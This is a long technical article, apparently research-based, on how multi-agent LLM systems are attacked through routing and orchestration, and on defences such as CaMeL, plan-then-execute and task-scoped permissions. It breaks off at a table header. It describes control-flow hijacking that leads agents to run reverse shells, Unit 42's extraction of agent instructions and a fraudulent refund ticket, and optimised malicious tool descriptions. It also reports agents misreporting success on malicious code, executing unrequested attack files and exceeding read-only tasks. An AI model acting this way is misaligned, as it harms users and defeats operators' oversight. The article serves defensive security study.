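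These systems ran code that their models would usually refuse to run. When a user directly asked for a reverse shell, systems built on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never opened one. In the web attack, they ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts. Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, but the file-browsing agent then wrote some and the code-execution agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

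The researchers also tried three prompt injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. They conclude that their attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, is fundamentally different from indirect prompt injection. That depends partly on how indirect prompt injection is defined, because a fake error that tells the system to run a file is still an instruction that arrives as data, which fits the broader definition. The comparison shows that testing a system against only a few well-known templates can make it look much safer than it is.

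In the systems with an orchestrator, the attacker's text added a permission to the task. The file-reading agent could open files, while the code-execution agent could run programs. Limiting the system to the user's rights would not have helped much, because people are generally allowed to run programs on their own computers. A task grant would have helped, since a request to show a file justifies only reading it. The grant would have helped less if the user had asked the system to write and test a program, because it would then have included permission to run code.

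Developers often run such systems inside an isolated container, which limits damage to the user's computer but doesn't protect data that the agents need inside the container. In separate tests on CrewAI, the planted text contained instructions to compile a profile of the user from stored personal information and send it to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts, depending on the models and on whether the text came from a file or a web page.

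The Round-Robin results show that an attacker may not need to steer the choice of agent. In that configuration, the developer fixes the order in which agents take turns, so no text can change it. The web attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts. The code-execution agent got a turn whatever the user asked for, and it could see part of what the other agents had done. The attack did not expand permissions, because every request already had access to code execution. Replacing a model router with a fixed sequence therefore gives no protection if the sequence includes powerful agents that the task doesn't need.

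In one AutoGen run, the user asked the system to describe a harmless file. The system did so, then explored the rest of the folder unprompted, found one of the researchers' attack files and executed it. The untrusted content that can influence a run may therefore include anything the agents can open, even if the user never mentioned it.

All four models in these experiments date from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The design weakness does not depend on the model, however, because an orchestrator that chooses the next agent based on other agents' reports has to decide which reports to trust.

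### Messages from a user who already has access

In the previous attacks, the user was the victim. In April 2026, Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* examined what a hostile user could do through an ordinary chat window. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested applications built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and running agents.

Bedrock offers two ways to coordinate several agents. In supervisor mode, a supervisor reads every request, splits it into parts and delegates them. In supervisor with routing mode, a lighter router reads each request first, sends simple ones straight to the agent that fits best, and passes complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor.

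The researchers used a sample application from Amazon, in which a supervisor works with three agents that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. They assumed the attacker was a legitimate user of the chat window. The application ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompt templates, and the researchers left Bedrock's guardrails and pre-processing stage off.

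The researchers first worked out which mode the application used. The default templates for the router and the supervisor contain different markers, so they wrote a message that would produce one reply if a router read it and another if the supervisor did. They then tried to get a list of the agents. The supervisor's template contains an instruction not to reveal them, but the supervisor described what each one did when asked about the system's capabilities in general terms. The question was too broad for any single agent, so it reached the supervisor even in routing mode.

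To reach a chosen agent in supervisor mode, the message had to indicate which agent should receive it and get the supervisor to forward it unchanged, since paraphrasing could spoil the attack. In routing mode, the message only had to look like a request in the target agent's field. The router then worked as designed, by matching the message to an agent by subject.

Unit 42 demonstrated three outcomes:

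- In supervisor mode, the solar panel agent paraphrased its own instructions.
- In routing mode, the peak demand agent described its tools, including their required inputs and expected outputs.
- In supervisor mode, the solar panel agent created a fraudulent support ticket containing a refund and free credits for the attacker.

The tool Unit 42 demonstrated only creates tickets, so any payment would depend on what people or software did with the ticket afterwards. Unit 42 nevertheless describes the ticket as issuing the refund.

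The researchers found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Switching on its built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack they had demonstrated, and they worked with Amazon's security team to confirm that the guardrails and pre-processing were effective when properly configured. That result applies only to the messages they used, which an attacker could reword.

The hostile messages changed which agent received the attacker's words but added no permissions. All three agents served the same chat window, and a customer with a real hardware fault could have caused the solar panel agent to create a ticket. A task grant offers no extra protection against a hostile user. The missing limit belongs under Rights(user), together with the operator's rules about which requests a ticket may contain. Unit 42 notes that the tool should handle only solar panel problems that the system cannot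 resolve automatically, but nothing outside the model seems to have enforced this.

The same method would be more dangerous if one of the agents had administrative tools and ran on its own credentials. The leaked tool descriptions would also help an attacker write more precise text for another attack route, such as a planted document.

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that combines a particular phrase in the user's message with a template that the attacker has hidden in the prompt of one remote agent. The attack activates only if the router sends the part of the request containing the phrase to that agent. The phrase and the template each look harmless, so a content filter that inspects each message separately may find nothing wrong.

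The experiments route requests with a formula instead of a model. A request about an account goes to the compromised agent with probability α, or min(1, α + ρ) if it contains the phrase. The attacker can set ρ, so the experiments assume that text can steer the router. An attack succeeds if the compromised agent outputs a reserved marker, and no extra permission is involved. The work therefore shows why routing matters to such an attack, but not how easily text can steer a real router.

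### Misleading identities in the agent registry

An attacker who can change an agent's registry entry doesn't need to get a hostile message to the router. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much an orchestrator's decisions depend on the identity each sub-agent displays. Their benchmark, TrustFork, was published in September 2026 and contains 1,890 tasks.

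In each task, an orchestrator chooses among four sub-agents. It cannot change files itself, so it has to delegate. Three sub-agents have goals that match the user's. The fourth has a private goal, which may be to ignore a risk, carry out an attack hidden in the task, or seek more authority. The attacks include web pages with planted instructions, poisoned memory files and malicious add-ons.

The researchers varied the information in the list of sub-agents that the orchestrator sees. The list might hide the sub-agents' identities, or show each one's model, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. These labels could be true or false. The researchers tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in up to three harnesses, the programs that run the agents and pass messages between them. This gave 16 systems and 27,826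 valid runs.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the system had a cache-cleaning add-on whose script deleted every cache directory. The researchers had reversed the sub-agents' family labels. The orchestrator had a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to its own family run the cleaner, while the sub-agent actually from that family only inspected the script. Another sub-agent checked the result after the deletion, and the system reported success.

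Reversing the family labels led the orchestrator to obtain the risky response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The effect on its later decisions was smaller. The risky sub-agent received work in 77.7% of tasks, up from 62.3%, and its response governed what the system executed in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%.

Some of this increase may come from a different set of sub-agents rather than from the labels. Each risk scenario has 63 tasks, exactly enough for one task per combination of seven ways of displaying identity, three private goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult. The tasks therefore can't test each combination with all four of the benchmark's selections of underlying models. In the published examples that compare true and altered labels, the selection of models changes along with the label.

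The orchestrators also usually acted on the risky sub-agent's response even when another sub-agent provided evidence against it. They did so in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100.0% across the systems. When orchestrators were free to choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence contradicting any response. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with expert labels on whether the risky sub-agent had kept control in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

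False labels changed the choice of sub-agent but not the permissions available to it. The benchmark holds permissions fixed and gives every sub-agent the workspace and coding tools needed for the task, so Table[h] in the permission formula is broadly the same whichever of the four sub-agents is chosen as h. Mao and colleagues instead measure what they call operational authority, meaning which sub-agents the orchestrator trusts to check the work and which it allows to change it.

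An orchestrator can assign this authority in words without any software enforcing it. In one run, a user asked for a list of saved contacts, and the orchestrator gave a sub-agent a read-only task. But the sub-agent edited a phone number, following instructions in a poisoned memory file. The read-only limit seems to have been only an instruction. A task grant derived from the user's request and enforced by code would have blocked the edit. Such a grant would be less useful in the disk-space example, where the request justifies deleting some files.

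A misleading label could give an agent more permissions in a system that assigns them by identity. For example, if an operator gives write access only to agents labelled as frontier models, an attacker who can change a read-only agent's label can give it write access. Proof that labels are true would prevent this deception, but an orchestrator could still give too much weight to a true label. When Mao and colleagues tested such proof with one orchestrator model, final harm scores rose in all three harnesses, though by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale in one of them.

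### Descriptions that attract the router

An attacker can also write a handler's description so that the router selects that handler. Most of the evidence concerns tools, but it is also relevant to agents because toolkits such as OpenAI's present agents to the model as tools.

*ToolTweak* (2025) tests an automatic method that repeatedly edits a tool's name and description until agents prefer it to equally capable alternatives. The method raised the tool's selection rate from about 20% to as much as 81%. A company could use this method to take business from competitors without intending any harm to users, and an operator might not notice anything wrong if the tool worked properly.

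In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) study an attacker who publishes a malicious copy of a useful tool in a marketplace for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to external tools. The copy may do the job the agent expects while also doing something hidden. An agent usually sees only the message a tool returns, so it can't tell whether anything else happened.

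The attacker never sees the target agent, its instructions or its users' requests, and instead prepares the description on a substitute agent. Let D be the descriptions of the other available tools, and let d₀ be the description of the genuine tool that the attacker wants to displace. If M is the model that selects a tool, the attacker looks for a description d that solves

maximise Pr[M(q, D ∪ {d}) = d], subject to Δ(d, d₀) ≤ η

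The probability is taken over different requests q for the same task, such as several ways of asking to add a user to a database. Δ measures how much the new description differs in meaning from the genuine one, and η is the largest difference allowed. The attacker wants the agent to choose the malicious tool as often as possible while keeping the tool's description close to the genuine one.

Dai and colleagues use a language model to search for such a description. The model starts with variations on the genuine tool's description, and the substitute agent chooses between the malicious tool, the genuine tool and several others. The model then rewrites the descriptions, using examples of those that succeeded and failed. It also receives each description's perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text is to a language model, and tries to lower it so that the description reads naturally. Without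 the examples or other refinements, the search succeeded only 40% of the time.

The complete method had an average attack success rate of 83.23%. The rate was 92.13% on GPT-5, which the researchers had not used when preparing the descriptions. An attack counted as successful whenever the agent selected the malicious tool, so these figures don't measure how often a hidden action would cause harm. They also can't be compared directly with the rates that Triedman and colleagues report, which count an attack as successful only if the system executes the attacker's code.

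The descriptions were also hard to detect. Earlier attacks often explicitly told the agent to choose a particular tool, and detectors caught some of these attacks every time. The most successful detector flagged only 4.25% of the new descriptions. Human participants found them less suspicious than the other malicious descriptions in the study. An operator who reviews each entry before adding it to the registry could therefore approve one of these tools.

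The permission formula does not stop this attack even when all three terms are present. If a user asks the agent to add someone to a database, the task grant permits that action, and the user may have the right to perform it. The malicious tool appears to perform the same action as the genuine one, so the set of permitted actions does not grow. However, the attacker receives the data in the call and any credential the software sends with it.

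The table is the weak point because the permission formula relies on the operator to decide what goes into it, and an operator who adds a tool from an open marketplace accepts a handler written by a stranger. The user's rights and the task grant can still reduce the damage if the software sends only a narrow credential. For example, a tool with permission to read one invoice cannot use that permission to issue a refund. To keep the invoice from the attacker, the system would also have to specify which provider's tool may receive the invoice.

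## Choosing the handler without reading untrusted text

A planted ticket or web page can steer a router only if the router reads it. The most direct defence is therefore to take c out of R(q, c), so that the choice of handler depends on the user's request alone:

h = R(q)

This requirement applies to every choice of handler during the run, including hand-overs. In the invoice example, the system has to fix any hand-over before it opens the invoice, so that the payer's note can't start the administration handler. A third party can then reach only the billing handler's two permissions, instead of all five, when the permission table is the only limit. A hostile user can still reach all five because she writes q.

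The four main ways to keep c out of the choice of handler differ mostly in what the agent can still do with outside content.

### Fixed routing on metadata

In the strictest design, code chooses the handler h without a model, using only metadata m, such as the channel a message arrived on or the account that sent it, so h = R(m). The wording of a message therefore cannot change the choice. OpenClaw's bindings work this way.

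The metadata has to come from a source the attacker cannot write to. Anyone can type a finance director's address into the "From" line of an email, so a rule that sends her mail to a payments handler is safe only if the mail system verifies the sender. The receiving channel is harder to fake, but everyone who can post in a channel can start its handler. If an operator connects a public email address to a handler that issues refunds, anyone can start that handler by sending an email.

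Fixed routing also settles only the first choice, so the operator has to fix later hand-overs as well or remove them.

### The action-selector pattern

A support desk with a single chat window needs a router that can interpret natural language. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the action-selector pattern for this. A model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed set and never receives the results of those actions. In the paper's example, a customer-service bot can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password-change page.

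The protection comes from withholding the results, not from the fixed set, because it leaves the model with nothing to read except the request.

This makes the agent much less useful. Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, noted in June 2025 that such an agent can send the user to a web page but cannot read a page or an email and act on it. On our support desk, the action-selector could display the customer's invoice but not summarise it. The operator could relax this restriction by letting the chosen handler read the invoice, as long as the handler's output goes to the customer and never back to the router.

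In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for a furniture retailer's chatbot, developers write a list of acceptable requests. Software converts the customer's message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and runs the closest request on the developers' list. The chatbot refuses requests that the developers didn't foresee. An attacker might still craft a message that matches the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to run.

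### Plan-then-execute

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent can use what its tools return. A model reads the request and writes a fixed list of actions, which software then carries out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read today's calendar and then email the boss at a stated address. The body of the email stays blank until the calendar arrives. A hostile calendar entry can change the body, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

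In a system with several handlers, the plan lists which ones to call. For "refund the duplicate charge and email me a receipt", the plan might call the billing handler to find and refund the charge, then a mail handler to send the receipt. Limiting the system to this plan is a form of control-flow integrity, the software security property that a program can follow only paths approved in advance.

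The planner has to anticipate every step the task might need. If the second charge turns out to belong to a forgotten subscription, the plan has no step for cancelling it, so the system has to stop or ask the customer. An agent that answers questions from a database has a similar problem, because it can no longer look at the results and decide to run another query.

### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

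Under plan-then-execute, the same model may write the plan and later fill in the plan's missing values after reading hostile text. The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits these jobs between two models. A privileged model reads the request, makes the plan and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content.

Suppose the quarantined model finds an email address in a document. Ordinary software stores the address in a variable, and the privileged model can request a message to that variable's address without seeing the address itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains in a formal treatment of the pattern that an instruction hidden in the document cannot make the privileged model call a tool, because the privileged model never reads the instruction.

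CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern by having the privileged model write a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice summary, a simplified program might be:

```
invoice = billing.read_last_invoice()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this invoice", invoice)
reply_to_customer(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before the system fetches the invoice. The payer's note reaches only the quarantined model on the second line, where it can corrupt the summary. No line calls the administration handler, so the note cannot start it.

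*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes an interpreter that executes the program, makes the tool calls, and uses labelled variables to store the values that the quarantined model extracts. At each tool call, the interpreter also checks policies written as Python functions. A policy might block an email containing private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data.

ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a related design in a commercial product that manages employees' access rights. Its privileged agents can approve or deny access requests but never see the employee's own words. Quarantined agents read the stated reason and usually reduce it to a value from a fixed list. If an employee writes that a request is critical and demands immediate approval, the system records that someone considers it urgent and discards the demand. An employee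 who invents a convincing emergency could still influence the decision, because the privileged agent acts on the value the quarantined agent picks. ConductorOne gives no test results.

### Tests of CaMeL

*AgentDyn* (2026) summarises CaMeL's performance on the AgentDojo benchmark as near-zero attack success with high utility, meaning that the agent still completes most ordinary tasks. Later tests also found that few attacks succeed, but several found a much larger loss of utility.

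The most useful tests of what isolating the planner achieves by itself are those with CaMeL's policies switched off. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran such tests with five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each configuration. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The remaining successes all occurred when one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction.

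Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may be due to the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures arose because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In several runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program continued with the wrong data because the planner had not included a check for this.

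Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its policies off and then on, to compare it with their own system, Randori. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the last column counts only completed runs.

| Model | CaMeL's policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
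| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Isolating the planner stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The policies stopped the rest, but the number of completed tasks fell by almost half.

Garby and colleagues explain much of this by comparing what each attack needs with what each task needs. In 97 of the 144 pairs of a user task and an attack, the attack requires a tool call or file that a plan for that task would never include. For example, if the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment that an attacker could redirect. In the other 47 pairs, the plan could contain everything the attack needs.

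AgentDojo also suits this kind of defence unusually well. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so an agent that never replans loses little. CaMeL did worse on some other tests. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, CaMeL completed only 13.3% of tasks with no attack present, averaged across models. The researchers wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, so stricter or looser ones might have given a different result.

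*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced attack success on a set of newly generated cases from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence compared, but had a utility of 27.5%. PromptArmor, another defence, had an attack success rate of 7.5% and a utility of 90%, and many operators would probably prefer that tradeoff.

### Agent descriptions as a second input

A router that reads no untrusted content from the task still has to know which handlers exist. If D is the set of names and descriptions in the agent registry, the router's choice is h = R(q, D). CaMeL does not remove the dependence on D. Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions among the trusted information that determines the plan, so a hostile description reaches the privileged model directly.

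A company that writes its own descriptions can review them and then lock the registry, but that isn't possible in an open marketplace.

*Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, ANTAP, that picks agents by their performance on a set of trusted test questions, without using their descriptions at all. Before going into service, each agent answers N questions. It scores +1 for each question it answers correctly without making an unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise.

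Let Q be a matrix whose N rows are the embeddings of the test questions, and let Y contain the scores, with one row per agent. ANTAP fits a matrix W that predicts the scores from the embeddings:

W = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the fit stable. When a new request arrives, the router computes its embedding z and multiplies:

s = Wz

The vector s holds one predicted score per agent, and the agent with the highest score gets the request. Since no description appears in either formula, no instruction in a description can affect the result.

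In the main test, ANTAP chose among four ordinary agents and a malicious one. The malicious agent's description contained an instruction to send it every request. Its answers were always wrong, so it was never the right choice. The attack success rate is the share of requests that went to the malicious agent.

| Router | MMLU questions | BIG-Bench Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ANTAP | 0.2% | 0.4% |
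| EmbedLLM, which also uses embeddings | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| AutoGen's router, which reads descriptions | 75.3% | 67.3% |

ANTAP's low rates follow almost directly from its design, because it never received the attack. AutoGen's rates depend heavily on the set-up. Its router ran on a small 3-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison of system settings, AutoGen's attack success rate was only 24.69% in the default configuration, and a stronger model might lower it further.

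ANTAP relies on the test instead of the descriptions, but an agent could behave well during testing and misbehave later. Alsheich and colleagues therefore also tried agents with a hidden trigger phrase. ANTAP sent at most 2.4% of the triggered requests to these agents, but half of its test questions had contained the trigger. The rate stayed below 5% when they left those questions out. They attribute this to the malicious agent's low accuracy on ordinary questions, which was only about a third, compared with about 71% for the best ordinary agent. A capable agent with an untested trigger would presumably still score well.

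The router still reads the user's request. In another experiment, every request was harmful, and an attack succeeded if the router sent the request to an agent that complied. The researchers then added up to 16 words to each request, chosen to steer it towards such an agent. This raised the success rate against EmbedLLM from 64.2% to more than 86%. The words had less effect on ANTAP, where the rate went from 54.55% to between 55% and 63%, but ANTAP was already making the wrong choice for more than half of the requests.

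### Requests whose action is in the untrusted text

Some requests cannot be routed from trusted text because they don't name an action. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content:

- A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one that the user types out.
- A param-open request names the action but leaves some details to outside content, such as paying the bill in a particular file.
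- An action-open request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

The defences that *AutoDojo* tested were less effective when requests left more for outside content to determine. "Do what this email asks" is action-open, so R(q) has no basis for choosing between the billing and administration handlers. The system can either refuse the request or use the email to choose a handler and accept the risk.

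A planner can also let untrusted text determine what the agent does without breaking the rules of the dual-LLM pattern. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. The planner never saw the file, but whoever wrote it could choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way, using tools that a normal plan for the task would not have included.

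Randori makes such exceptions explicit. Its planner can mark certain untrusted values in advance as acceptable for a sensitive call, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With it, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Tracking where data came from cannot stop such attacks, because the system would have to judge whether the payment looked suspicious.

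It is safer to split action-open requests into two steps. First, a handler that cannot change anything reads the email and tells the user what it asks for. The user then confirms a specific action, and her reply becomes a new q that the router can use. This depends on her reading the summary carefully, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The attacker's text can also make the summary misleading, so the confirmation should show the exact recipient and amount that the software will use.

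### Pasted text, attacker-chosen values and branches

Isolation also fails when a user pastes a stranger's text into her request, because the router or planner then reads that text as part of q. Plan-then-execute and the dual-LLM pattern don't protect against this, and neither does ROPE, whose policy-setting model also reads only trusted input.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's message from the model's context once the system has turned it into something like a database query. The message then can't affect how a model presents the results, but it has already influenced the choice of query. A separate box for pasted material would help more, but only if customers used it.

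Even when the request is clean, an attacker can supply the values in a fixed plan. If a user asks an assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, the plan has to include a search and a reply. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant search for something confidential and include it in the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent has committed to using only a search command and a move command. An attacker could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In both cases the system follows the approved sequence of actions.

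Plans with branches let the attacker back into the choice of handler. A planner that can't see the invoice may write a program that calls the billing handler if the account is in order and the administration handler if the user's role looks wrong. The quarantined model reads the invoice and reports which condition holds, so the payer's note can determine which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer, calls this branch steering. If Plan(q) is the set of handlers that appear anywhere in the program, then

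Reach(q) = ⋃ Table[h], over every h in Plan(q) that some c can cause to run

An attacker never has more handlers to choose from than with a router that reads c freely, and often has far fewer. But a planner that prepares for more possibilities gives the attacker more handlers. Agents that operate a computer need plans with many branches because they can't predict what will appear on the screen. Larger commercial models retained at most 57% of their performance when everything was planned in advance.

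CaMeL's labels don't always record this influence. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter changes a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to that variable. Suppose a program sets the handler to "administration", then changes it to "billing" unless the invoice reports a problem with the user's role. If the attacker's note reports such a problem, the program skips the change, and the variable keeps its trusted label even though the note determined its value.

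### Permissions after an isolated choice

None of these routing designs reduces the permissions in the table. For the invoice summary, R(q) correctly returns the billing handler. But if that handler runs as an ordinary agent, the payer's note can still trigger a refund without changing which handler is selected.

An isolated router can also make mistakes. "Fix the problem with my account" could refer to a charge or to a user's role, and a model may send it to the administration handler even with no attacker involved. Keeping untrusted text away from the router makes a bad choice less likely. But a badly chosen handler still starts with every permission in its row of the table unless separate code removes the ones this request doesn't need.

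## Resolving permissions after the handler is chosen

After the router chooses a handler, ordinary code can remove the unneeded permissions before the handler makes its first call. The system already has the handler's name, the user's identity and the request, which is enough to intersect the operator's table with the user's rights and the task grant.

### The resolution algorithm

In the version below, `user` comes from the sign-in, and no model can edit `registry` or `table`.

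```
grant = task_grant(request)          # before any untrusted text arrives
name = router(request, context)
while name is not DONE:
    if name not in registry: refuse and stop
    allowed = table[name] ∩ rights(user) ∩ grant
    if allowed is empty: refuse and stop
    credentials = issue(allowed, user, name, lifetime = 60 seconds)
    name = run(name, credentials)    # DONE, or the next handler's name
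    revoke(credentials)
```

The code accepts only a handler name from a closed list. If the router returns a name that isn't on the list, or attaches permissions to the name, the run ends.

The line that computes `allowed` is the policy decision point. The next step issues short-lived credentials that cover only the permissions in `allowed`. If a service offers only one powerful key, the key stays at the enforcement point and the handler gets a token that works only there.

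The handler must start with no credentials, because a payment key left in its configuration would let it bypass `allowed`. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted for this purpose and leaves scoping decisions to the orchestrator and the credential service.

To hand over, a handler returns the name of the next handler, and the loop resolves permissions again from the new handler's row. The old handler's credentials end when it does, so permissions cannot accumulate across a chain of hand-overs. Each pass also rereads the user's rights, which may have changed. Credentials can still go out of date between passes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that make lasting changes based on an approval or other evidence that was valid only earlier in the run. Short-lived credentials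 reduce this risk, but removing it requires a check at the moment of the change.

### A correct choice and a hijacked one

Suppose the customer asks the support desk to summarise her last invoice, and the grant permits only reading an invoice. The router correctly returns "billing". That row of the table and her own rights both allow reading invoices and issuing refunds, but the grant excludes refunds. The handler opens the invoice and finds the payer's note. If the model follows the note and requests a refund, the enforcement point rejects the call because no credential covers it.

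If the note causes the billing handler's model to hand over to the administration handler, the code finds that name in the registry and loads its row, which allows reading any record and setting roles. The customer has neither right, so `allowed` is empty and the run stops before the administration handler starts. If the signed-in user were an administrator, they would have both rights, and only the grant would remove these permissions from `allowed`.

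This example compares permissions by name. In a real system, "read any record" covers the invoice, so code that compares what permissions cover would start the administration handler with permission to read only that invoice. This is also safe, and the customer might still get her summary. When two permissions overlap, the code must keep the narrower one, because the broader one would allow access that the other does not.

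Web frameworks have long worked in this order. In Microsoft's ASP.NET Core, a routing step matches the requested web address to an endpoint, the piece of code that will answer it. An authorisation step then checks whether the signed-in user meets the requirements attached to that endpoint, such as having a particular role. The framework runs the endpoint only after this check. By default, an endpoint with no requirements is open to everyone, whereas a handler with no row in the table should get no permissions.

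Cross-site request forgery on the web also shows why the user's rights are not enough. A hostile page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request she never intended, and the endpoint's role check passes because she has the role. Websites therefore need separate evidence that the request came from their own pages. The task grant has a similar purpose in an agent system.

### Where the task grant comes from

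The intersection is easy to compute once the grant exists. A system can get the grant by looking the task up in a table, asking the user, or having a model interpret the request.

An operator's table gives each task type a fixed set of permissions. "Explain an invoice" might allow reading one invoice, and "return a duplicate charge" might add one refund. A customer can pick the type from a menu, or a classifier can assign it from her message. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture* uses a classifier to predict the full set of permissions from the task description before the run starts, so an agent that attackers later compromise cannot influence the prediction.

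People can review and test a table in advance, but it fails on unlisted tasks, such as cancelling the forgotten subscription behind a second charge. An operator who receives many such requests may broaden the table's permissions until they resemble the handlers' standing permissions. A classifier can also assign the wrong task type, particularly when a message contains two requests.

With explicit consent, the system lists the permissions it needs and the user approves them, so the system doesn't have to guess what she wants. This can fail because of the fatigue that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about, or because the wrong person answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount a case from tests on live agents in *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization*. An agent asked for confirmation before a drastic action, and somebody other than its owner approved.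 The model was right to ask, but no code checked who was answering. The user should therefore give consent on a signed-in screen that the agent cannot fill in.

Users may also not understand what they are approving. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that phone app developers set access policies, whereas an agent often has only a user who types a task and may know nothing about security. The paper suggests that models could help by asking the user about gaps in the request. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues treat submitting a task as consent to only the specific operations it implies. A request to send Bob $100 authorises that transfer, whereas common web authorisation schemes would permit the agent to make transfers in general.

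The system still has to work out which permissions the user's request implies. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a model that sees only the system prompt and the user's task writes rules for the network addresses, files and commands the agent may use. Its instructions require it to leave out anything the task does not need. If the need is unclear, the action goes into a queue for the user to approve. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) instead matches the meaning of the task to existing permission scopes.

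A model that writes the grant can make it too narrow. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) compared their system, AgentCap, with Progent, which uses a model to generate policies at run time. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often restricted arguments to values the model had predicted and blocked legitimate calls that used other values. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap because the researchers had read the benchmark's task descriptions before writing AgentCap's policies.

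A grant that is too broad is harder to notice, because the task succeeds. An attacker can use the extra permissions, although the damage is limited to what both the user's rights and the handler's row allow. If a classifier or model derives the grant from the request, a stranger's text pasted into the request can also widen the grant.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that no single source should define a complete permission. Each source may fill only certain fields, and the result can narrow the user's authority but never widen it. On the support desk, a payer's note could not fill any field, because the action would come from the request, the charge from the billing records, and the largest refund from the operator's rules.

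### Measuring what a correct grant prevents

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what happens when the grant is already correct. Each test gives the model an ordinary task, such as summarising a report, and content containing a planted instruction, such as one to delete the report. The software records the model's next request, restores the original state, and submits the identical request under several kinds of credential, so differences between the results cannot come from the model making different choices.

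This separates two events. Let C be 1 if the model requests something outside the task's authority, and 0 otherwise. Let E be 1 if the service executes the request. Harmful execution is then

H = C × E

Scoped credentials can reduce E, but they leave C unchanged.

The main experiment used 128 handwritten scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each attacked scenario ten times with each of five small models. The broad token was valid for every action. The scoped token listed the actions and resources the task needed.

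| Model | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Harmful share of valid decisions | Safe next step after a scoped refusal |
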